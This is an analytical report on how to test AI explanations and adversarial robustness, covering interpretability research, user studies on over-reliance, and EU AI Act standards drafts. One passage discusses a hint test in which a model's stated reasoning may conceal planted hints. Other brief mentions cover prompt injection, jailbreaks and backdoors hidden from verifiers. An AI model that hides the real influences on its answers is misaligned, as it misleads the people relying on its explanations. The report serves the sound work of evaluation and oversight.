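Researchers disagree about which parts of a model an explanation should refer to. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, using weaker tools on an older model, found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

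The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as a single function and how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide. Two inspectors using different thresholds could report quite different figures for the same model.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest that it mixes two unrelated subjects, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

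Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons by intervention in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a judge used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Because random text is an easy comparison, a description such as "boats" could do well even if the neuron responded only to sinking ships. A standard should therefore also require tests against near misses, such as passages about boats that are not sinking.

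The strongest objection so far is that a model needs too many neurons to process each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs to process one token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Both sides may be right, since each neuron can have a clear job even if a single token depends on so many of them that no inspector could read the explanation.

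Directions, the units that sparse autoencoders produce, are also in dispute. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single direction that steers a model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. An inspector therefore can't assume that a direction labelled "negative sentiment" at one strength means the same at another, although a critic could call these directions unnatural because Hewitt found them by optimisation.

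### What an inspection standard could require

A standard could let the maker choose the unit of analysis, such as neurons or autoencoder features, and require a claim about behaviour, as in the postcode example. Prescribing the unit would commit the standard to one side of this dispute and might soon make it out of date. The maker would name the components and predict the effect of changing them. The laboratory would then change those components, measure the effect on applications the maker hasn't seen, compare it with the effect of changing random components, and check for side effects. The laboratory would need the model's parameters and permission to alter a copy.

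Such a test can show that certain neurons carry the postcode into the decision, but not that nothing else does, which is what a bank would most like to certify. The leading teams no longer expect a complete account of how a model works soon. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, and Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic.

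The hint test is ready for a more limited use in testing stated reasoning. A standard could fix the hints, how they reach the model, which text to examine and what counts as acknowledging a hint, and require people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts. If the reasoning often conceals planted hints, the maker shouldn't be allowed to tell customers that it gives the real reason for the model's answers. Passing the test wouldn't entitle the maker to make that claim either, because a model that acknowledges every planted hint may still conceal other influences.

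## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who receives it

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Suppose a bank explains that an applicant's postcode lowered the score by 12 points. An engineer can look for the cause in the training data, and an auditor can check whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity. The applicant can't do much about it without moving house. The loan officer, who has to decide whether to overrule the model, still doesn't know whether the score is wrong.

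NIST made an early attempt to list what explanations should achieve, with a 2020 draft intended to start a conversation. In the final version, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers understand the explanation.
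- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness. The document sets no pass marks, and Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to test knowledge limits.

A system could also satisfy these principles without helping anyone make better decisions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge what had caused patients' respiratory failure. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model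 had used. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps may have helped a little when the advice was biased, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), and the clinicians were still clearly less accurate than without AI.

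### Four kinds of test

A laboratory can test an explanation by giving people a task and comparing their results with those of a control group. The table shows four such tasks.

| Participants' task | Control condition | Outcome | Usual flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | The same cases without explanations | Share of outputs predicted correctly | Treating this as proof that people will notice the model's mistakes |
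| Detect the model's errors | The same outputs without explanations | Shares of wrong outputs rejected and correct outputs accepted | Including only correct outputs, or measuring trust |
| Make a decision with the model's advice | The same advice without explanations | Share of correct decisions | Comparing only with people who had no advice |
| Contest a decision | The same decision without reasons | Shares of wrong and correct decisions contested | Asking whether people found the notice fair or satisfying |

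In the prediction task, participants either predict the output for a new case, or see a case with its output and predict how the output would change if the case changed in a stated way. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people that show why neither version is enough. Participants who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when they should, and seeing the workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

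A test of whether an explanation helps people detect errors must include some incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which all the diagnostic advice was correct, so the best strategy was to agree every time. Trust ratings don't measure error detection either, because someone who trusts every output would rate the system highly and catch none of its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

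When people make decisions with an AI, testing its explanations against a control group without AI can make them look far more useful than they are. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and explanations. The total gain was six points, but the explanations contributed only 0.8 of them, which was not statistically significant.

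Phillips and colleagues survey ways to test whether explanations are meaningful, but they do not include testing whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision, which may matter most to a refused applicant. A laboratory could plant a false figure in half of a set of loan files, give volunteers the files with refusal notices, and let them appeal. In the earlier example, the notice listed late payments but the error was in the credit-use figure, so most volunteers would probably check the wrong entry. Counting appeals alone would be misleading, because a vague notice might lead people to contest everything.

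### Explanations that make people agree more

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and explanations can increase it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model. Participants relied more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when they came with supporting details. They relied less on incorrect answers when these came with links to sources or when the explanation contained visible contradictions. A draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, a problem related to over-reliance.

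*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same effect can raise overall accuracy. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was correct in 75 percent of cases. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical data, or both. Accuracy was 61.8 percent with the advice alone and 66.9 percent when participants also saw both the explanation and the separate assessments.

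Participants who saw everything accepted 77.4 percent of the correct advice, compared with 67.8 percent in the group that saw only the advice. But they also rejected less of the wrong advice, 35.4 percent compared with 43.8 percent. The separate assessments accounted for most of this fall, and the written explanations had no detectable effect on how participants handled wrong advice. Every group did worse than the AI alone, so participants would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

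If *w* is the share of wrong advice, *a* the share of correct advice that people accept and *r* the share of wrong advice that they reject, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-w)\,a + w\,r$$

Putting the two groups' rates into this formula shows how far the result depends on the mix of cases:

| Share of wrong advice | Accuracy with advice alone | Accuracy with everything | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
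| 10% | 65.4% | 73.2% | +7.8 |
| 25% (as tested) | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 53.4% | 52.2% | −1.2 |

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way however often the advice is wrong, which is unlikely at the extremes. Still, a maker who chose the test cases could make the same interface look either very helpful or useless. A test should therefore set separate limits for *a* and *r*.

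In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions about incomes or school results. Some participants also saw written explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often, but none of the styles, including the persuasive ones, significantly changed participants' accuracy.

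Other experiments have found benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In a second study, where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations had little room to help because they added little that people couldn't already work out. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that explaining an AI's general logic helped experts judge their own ability and decide more effectively when to delegate a task to it.

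*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support. Compared with the same kind of support without explanations, it improved performance by only 0.09, based on 7,706 participants. This smaller gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice, and weaker studies probably exaggerate what explanations add.

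### What a standard would have to fix

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites the argument that a law requiring human oversight should also define the conditions for it, but finds that research has not yet clearly established those conditions. A standard can still specify how to measure whether a particular explanation helps.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the product. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online for a tutoring task. When the AI gave only a label, the tutors over-relied on it in 66.0 percent of cases and the online participants in 75.5 percent. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly, so a laboratory can't apply a fixed correction to results from online participants.

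The tasks should come from the product's intended use, with correct answers that independent experts have established. Mistakes also need to have consequences for participants. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* warns that people may agree with an AI more readily in an experiment because errors have no consequences. One solution is to offer a bonus that participants can't earn just by following the AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90 percent accuracy, while the AI was right only 84 percent of the time.

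Testers have to fix the share of wrong outputs in advance, and the errors should include kinds that the product makes. The control group should see the same advice, including any confidence score that the product displays. In the beer-review task from the same 2020 study, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw explanations of the recommended answer were right 88 percent of the time. Without the confidence scores, the control group would have been easier to beat.

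Finally, the standard needs to set a minimum improvement. In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation between participants was 11.5 percentage points, so Haag's average of 0.09 standard deviations would correspond to about one point. Most current explanations would probably fail a requirement to improve on advice alone by five points. If the purpose of an explanation is to let people contest decisions, a better criterion might be that it increases successful challenges without making operators accept more wrong outputs.

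### How many participants?

Suppose a laboratory wants to detect an improvement from 70 to 75 percent accuracy. With a two-sided test comparing two proportions, a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real), each group has to make

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

judgements. That means 2,500 people if each judges one case. If each person judges 16 cases and all the judgements are independent, about 80 people per group are enough. But some people are better at the task than others, and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's judgements would raise the number to about 140. Mishra and colleagues found hardly any such differences in skill, and their 60 people per group could detect a difference of 5.9 points with the same power.

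Checking for over-reliance takes more people, because only the wrong outputs count. If 4 of the 16 outputs are wrong, detecting a fall from 40 to 35 percent in the share of wrong outputs that people reject requires about 370 people per group, even if the judgements are independent. A test with 80 people per group could easily confirm the gain in accuracy and miss this fall.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory only has to show some improvement. If the standard instead requires it to show a gain of more than two points, and the true gain is five, each group has to make about 3,500 judgements.

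### Cost and reuse

Participants' pay need not make user studies too expensive for routine certification if the product is for the general public. Mishra and colleagues paid £2.50 per person, so two groups of 370 would cost £1,850, plus recruitment fees and staff time. Specialists would cost much more. At an assumed 150 euros an hour, half an hour each from 740 doctors would cost 55,500 euros, and finding them could take months. Jabbour and colleagues' survey, for example, ran from April 2022 to January 2023.

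Language models might replace some of the participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests this by giving models that process both text and images the same tasks as people in earlier studies. On one text task, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their results only a little, while the human participants had more room to improve. Such models could help a maker discard poor designs before a trial, but they are unlikely to show reliably which errors people will miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends a small pilot without explanations, which can show what information people lack before anyone pays for a full study.

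A laboratory could also test a type of interface once and let many products reuse the result, but it is difficult to decide what counts as the same type. Haag found no significant difference in benefit between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that use similar examples, so the category alone is a poor guide to whether an explanation will help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the form of support has to match the task. A result for heatmaps on chest X-rays therefore shouldn't count for heatmaps on skin photographs.

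Model updates also limit the reuse of test results. Newer language models had appeared by the time Marusich and colleagues finished collecting their data. They compared texts from newer models with the originals and expected similar results, but they did not repeat the experiment with people. A reusable certificate would have to specify the display, the task, the intended users and the kinds of error covered. If a hospital replaces its diagnostic model but keeps the same heatmap display, and the new model makes different mistakes, the old result no longer shows whether doctors will catch them.

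## What the published and draft standards require

A European certificate for resistance to attack or for explanations would have to be based on the AI Act and the standards that spell out its details. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the bank.

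### The duties in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity, which means withstanding people who try, without authorisation, to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but the article doesn't specify what those measures must achieve.

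Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how to measure the result either. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with metrology authorities and others. The paragraph mentions accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics but not cybersecurity, so a narrow reading would exclude adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions to performance. On that view, the paragraph would also cover methods for measuring resistance to attack.

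Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The EU postponed Article 15 to these dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble mentions the delayed preparation of standards.

Providers will have to publish test results whether or not a common test exists by then. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions for use must include the level of robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". The article requires metrics for accuracy but doesn't expressly require them for robustness or cybersecurity. Suppose two makers of road-sign readers both report 80 percent robustness. The first tested its product on photographs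 with random noise added, while the second used a strong gradient attack. The second product is probably much harder to fool, but a buyer can't tell this from the figures.

The duties on explanations are even looser. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

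The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions, such as a refused loan applicant, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. They must ask the deployer for the explanation, which in the applicant's case is the bank. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also involve a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.

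None of these three articles expressly requires an explanation to match what the model computed. Article 86 arguably does so indirectly, since an applicant who is told the reason was income, when it was really their postcode, hasn't learned the main elements of the decision. But the bank may not know that the explanation is false, because it relies on what the provider's software reports. Harmonised standards won't help the bank much here, because the presumption of compliance they create covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, but not Article 86.

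### ISO/IEC 24029: two sentences on attacks

ISO/IEC 24029, the main international series on robustness, deals with neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, surveys existing methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal verification. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which test a sample of inputs.

ISO (2025) circulated a draft of part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 dated 8 December 2025. The German standards body DIN lists the February 2026 edition as a draft in its catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, Portail Qualité, lists the whole series as published in July 2026. The data sheet doesn't list the parts separately, so it doesn't show whether part 3 is final.

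Most of the draft's requirements concern planning and documentation. For example, a company developing a road-sign reader must at the start choose its metrics, set thresholds, and specify the changes the system should withstand, such as rain and poor light. If it can't set a threshold yet, it must do so during development, based on the system's ordinary performance. It must then test each change separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations.

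If the reader gets 96 percent of signs right in clear weather, 93 percent in rain and 86 percent in rain at night, its accuracy drops by 3 points in rain and 10 points in rain at night. It fails in rain at night if the threshold is 5 points for both conditions, but passes if the threshold for rain at night is 12 points.

ISO gives no figures for such thresholds. The organisation has to derive them from the task, the domain, the use case, and existing knowledge and good practice, and it has to justify its choice in the documentation. The draft describes several ways of measuring robustness:

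| Method | What the tester measures | When the system counts as robust |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference in performance between expected and unexpected conditions | The drop is below the organisation's threshold |
| Targeted test | The share of altered inputs on which the system fails, for example because a typing error changes its answer | The share is below the organisation's threshold |
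| Reliability engineering | The estimated probability that the system violates a robustness property | The probability is below the organisation's critical level |
| Separability or curvature | Mathematical features of the network that researchers have linked to robustness | No pass mark; the draft recommends these methods only for comparing models |

The choice of method can decide the result. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right. After someone adds typing errors, it gets ten of those 90 wrong but gets the ten it had missed right. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, so the performance drop is zero. But 20 of its answers have changed, so it fails a targeted stability test on 20 percent of inputs. The draft recommends using targeted tests to assess stability and measuring performance drops mainly for conditions outside the intended domain. These are only recommendations, however,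 so a maker is free to choose and has an incentive to pick the method that gives the better result.

Setting the threshold beforehand meets part of the fourth demand, because the maker can't change the threshold after seeing the score. But two identical products can still get opposite verdicts if their makers chose different thresholds. The problem with MLCommons' resilience gap also applies here, since a system that performs poorly to begin with has less performance to lose.

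The draft's last subclause covers adversarial robustness in two sentences. According to the first, robustness can be measured as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input. The second lists ways of producing the change, namely the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis", and ends with "etc". The two gradient methods are the attacks on image classifiers explained earlier. Mechanistic interpretability is a way of studying a model's internals, and it is unclear why the list includes it.

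Both sentences use the verb "can", which in a standard marks a possibility, so the subclause contains no requirement. It also does not specify how large the change may be, how many steps the attack takes or which loss it maximises. Croce and Hein's two versions of PGD, which gave very different accuracy figures for the same model, would both fit the description, as would the single-step attack.

The draft also defines adversarial robustness as a form of "in-domain" robustness, connects it with separability, and lists adversarial testing as one example of measuring a performance drop. None of these passages adds a procedure. A maker that measured the drop under attack would still be subject to the general rules on thresholds, but it could meet its own threshold by choosing a weak attack.

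The draft is more useful on what happens after the first test. When a network moves to different hardware or software, its arithmetic may change, and the organisation should check that the network still meets the thresholds. The check has to account for rounding and the order of calculations, both of which Szász and colleagues exploited to hide backdoors from verifiers. Once the system is in operation, the organisation has to regularly collect data from actual use and repeat the assessment, more often where the risks are higher.

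These rules cover changes in the network and in its surroundings, but not new attack methods.

The draft uses explanations to help judge robustness, under the name "relevance". The tester uses a feature attribution to see which inputs influenced an output, then considers whether the output is acceptable. ISO warns that a person interprets each result subjectively, and that generalising from these results amplifies that person's bias. The warning is accurate, but a laboratory would also need a rule for when two assessors disagree.

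### prEN 18282: the European draft on cybersecurity

The European standards for the AI Act come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations. Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 under development. The published ones include EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems under the Act. The documents that might contain product tests are still drafts, marked by the prefix "prEN".

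CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) supports Article 15(5), the paragraph on cybersecurity. On 7 May 2026, the committee submitted it to the national standards bodies for comment. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* from iTeh, a seller of standards, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

Most of the draft follows the wording of the law. A provider identifies its system's vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks, then selects measures. The draft groups measures against adversarial attacks under the five verbs used in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

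Clause 11 covers verification and testing. One heading is adversarial testing, with subheadings on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and carrying out the test, and what the attacker knows. A separate heading covers tests by red teams, groups of people who attack a system as a real adversary would. The last heading is "Acceptance criteria".

These are the right subjects for a robustness claim, but the public sample pages contain only the headings. The section headed "Acceptance criteria" could set a numerical limit, give a rule for choosing one, or only require a record of the choice. Clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 39, and its acceptance criteria start on the same page as the next clause, which leaves little space for separate limits for credit models, road-sign readers and chatbots.

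The sample pages do include the opening of the draft, which settles some points:

- The draft has no normative references. A normative reference makes the content of another document binding, so CEN/CENELEC have not adopted anyone else's test method in this way. If the standard has a binding procedure, it must be in its own pages.
- Where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures and justify them in its technical documentation.
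- The measures in the draft do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

The last point is simply honest, but the rule on alternatives is more concerning. It makes sense for defences, because adversarial training may be feasible for one product and not for another. If it also applies to tests, a provider could decide that an adaptive attack was not reasonably attainable and run a list of public attacks instead, which is a much weaker test.

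In the draft, an adversarial example contains a "small perturbation" compared with a typical input. The definition doesn't specify what counts as "small", and a sticker on a road sign or a freely worded jailbreak may not qualify. CEN/CENELEC define model evasion more broadly and treat direct and indirect prompt injection as separate attacks, so a provider can't simply ignore them. But a provider that tested only for adversarial examples as the draft defines them would miss much of what real attackers do.

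### prEN 18229: where robustness went

Anyone looking for the European standard on robustness first has to find the right number. In November 2024, the committee circulated a single working draft called the AI trustworthiness framework, as StandICT's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) records. (StandICT supports European experts who work on standards.) It was meant to answer five of the Commission's requests at once. The committee later divided it in two, and then into five:

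| Subject | November 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | single draft | Part 1 | Part 1 |
| Transparency | single draft | Part 1 | Part 2 |
| Human oversight | single draft | Part 1 | Part 3 |
| Accuracy | single draft | Part 2 | Part 4 |
| Robustness | single draft | Part 2 | Part 5 |

prEN 18229-5 now covers robustness. DIN opened its project for this part on 4 August 2026, and the project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists no draft. Even after the renumbering, DIN's page for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness", although it describes a standard on transparency. A guide by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, so a company that follows it today will get the wrong document.

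While the standard is missing, the guide offers some practical help, though it has no legal force. One of its examples is a system that detects false reports, meaning complaints about events that never happened. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces a random 5 percent of the words in each, and checks how the system responds. A second laboratory could repeat the test fairly easily, and the test would reveal a system that reacts erratically to harmless changes.

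A test that changes words at random would reveal little about how well the system withstands an attacker. In a 200-word report, the procedure changes ten words. If the verdict depends on one particular word, a random selection includes it in one variant out of twenty, so the measured failure rate is at most 5 percent. An attacker who has found that word and wants the system to accept a false report will change it every time.

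AESIA's guide also discusses relevance, the property for which the ISO draft uses attributions. It notes that two models can give different accounts of which inputs matter and both be valid, and suggests resolving such discrepancies by, for example, a vote. A vote produces a single, reproducible answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

Part 3, on human oversight, is further along. Its contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on testing for automation bias and another on interpreting outputs and on interpretation tools. The first clause goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias. A provider could meet that requirement with a warning in the manual, but a test would show whether people reject wrong outputs.

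Both clauses and three neighbouring clauses start on page 21, so the clause on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page. A clause that short can require a provider to run such a test, but it can hardly specify how to choose participants, the share of wrong outputs, the control group and the minimum effect.

### Explanations, red teaming and general security

The document closest to a standard on explanations is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability. It describes methods of explaining a model and relates them to what different groups of people want to know, which helps a provider choose between, say, a feature attribution and a counterfactual. But a catalogue of approaches isn't enough for a laboratory to check whether the explanation the provider chose is true of a particular model.

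The ISO/IEC 42119 series has the more promising title "Testing of AI", and one of its planned parts covers red teaming. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed the series as under development. A standard on red teaming could specify how a team records its attempts, how long it works and what access it has, but the results would still depend on who is on the team.

ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in May 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. The European cybersecurity draft cites it as a source for its definition of data poisoning. ISO/IEC 27090 can help a provider list the attacks worth testing, but because it is guidance, it contains no requirements that a product could fail.

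ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223. Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before they release it, and operators must test it before they put it into service. Both tests are mandatory ("shall"), but using independent testers is only recommended ("should"), so a company that tests its own product in private can still comply. A companion guide gives examples of how to meet the requirements, but the standard lets companies choose the attacks and set the pass mark.

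### The drafts against the five demands

The table compares the opening section's five demands on a standardised test with the three drafts that come closest to testing adversarial vulnerability or explainability. "Heading" means that the public pages show a heading on the subject but not the text below it.

| Demand | ISO/IEC 24029-3, robustness | prEN 18282, cybersecurity | prEN 18229-3, human oversight |
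|---|---|---|---|
| Defined property | The organisation specifies the domain and the changes to withstand | Definitions of adversarial example, model evasion and prompt injection | Headings on automation bias and on interpreting outputs |
| Defined procedure | A choice of methods; for attacks, only examples | Headings on test design and attacker knowledge | Heading on testing for automation bias |
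| Agreement between laboratories | Records of data and tools, but no comparison of laboratories | No heading | No heading |
| Limit set before the test | Yes, but the organisation chooses it | Heading on acceptance criteria | No heading |
| Evidence about behaviour in use | Representative data and regular checks in operation | No heading | No heading |

The row on agreement between laboratories is the weakest. An interlaboratory comparison would show whether the other provisions are precise enough. If five laboratories applied the two sentences on adversarial robustness to the same classifier and got widely different results, the committee would know that the provision needed more detail. Committees could run such a comparison before publication, and it would take little effort compared with the years they spend on a draft.

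### Who should set the limit?

There is a good argument for leaving the limit to the provider. The AI Act covers credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking, border control and medical devices, and no single figure suits them all. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the use case, the data and the type of model determine which changes matter and which tests make sense. A limit of 8/255 per pixel would be meaningless for software that ranks job applicants. The provider also knows its product better than a committee does, and any figure a committee set today might be out of date by the time the law applies.

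The argument justifies different limits, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving the procedure open. A skin-cancer classifier and a shop camera can have different pass marks even if the laboratories testing them run the same attack for the same number of steps and make the same checks for a stalled gradient. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission, in its request to the standards bodies, recognises the need for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. They found that the planned standards, which are meant to apply across all sectors, did not yet offer this level of detail. They propose a framework with several layers that take account of a system's context.

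IEEE 3129-2023, from the engineering association IEEE, is evidence that a committee can write a more specific standard when it covers only one kind of product. It applies to AI-based image recognition services, and specifies tests and indicators for measuring how they perform under common image corruptions and adversarial attacks. A provider that follows it gains no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce harmonised standards. Any fixed set of attacks will also become outdated, as AutoAttack has. Even so, the standard gives a laboratory tests to run, which the ISO draft's two sentences do not.

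A common procedure would also make the provider's own limit easier to challenge. For most systems in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to read its justification before the product goes on sale. An authority that asks for the file later may find a well-written case for tolerating a drop of 12 points under attack, but it has little to compare that figure with if every provider has used a different attack. If all providers had to use the same attack and similar products lost between 3 and 5 points, the provider would have to explain why its product needs a much higher limit.

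## Why the methods are late

The European drafts leave out much of what a laboratory would need, and they are late. Part of the delay comes from a heavy workload and too few experts, problems that more time would solve. Other causes would remain even if the committee had ten more years, because they concern who may examine a product, who pays for the examination and who decides how much failure is acceptable.

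### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the committee missed this deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and the committee missed the new deadline too.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the emergency measures the two organisations then took. In October 2025 their technical boards asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, the draft can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. If a researcher who studies attacks points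 out during the enquiry that a test is too vague, the test may therefore still be published unchanged.

The new calendar soon slipped. The table compares the plans in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for the committee, with what happened:

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
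| Quality management | Enquiry closes on 22 January 2026 | Published in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | New version before Christmas, comments settled by the end of January | Sent to national bodies for comment on 7 May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry opens on 11 February 2026 | Split in two; DIN opened a project for robustness in August 2026 and listed no draft |

By October 2026, quality management was the only subject with a finished harmonised standard. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so the committee didn't have to agree on how to measure a product. This probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the draft on risk management needs no laboratory test either and had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration by December 2025.

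The EU responded by postponing the duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Official Journal of the European Union dates 8 July 2026. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, but that can't be right, because the Parliament approved the text on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

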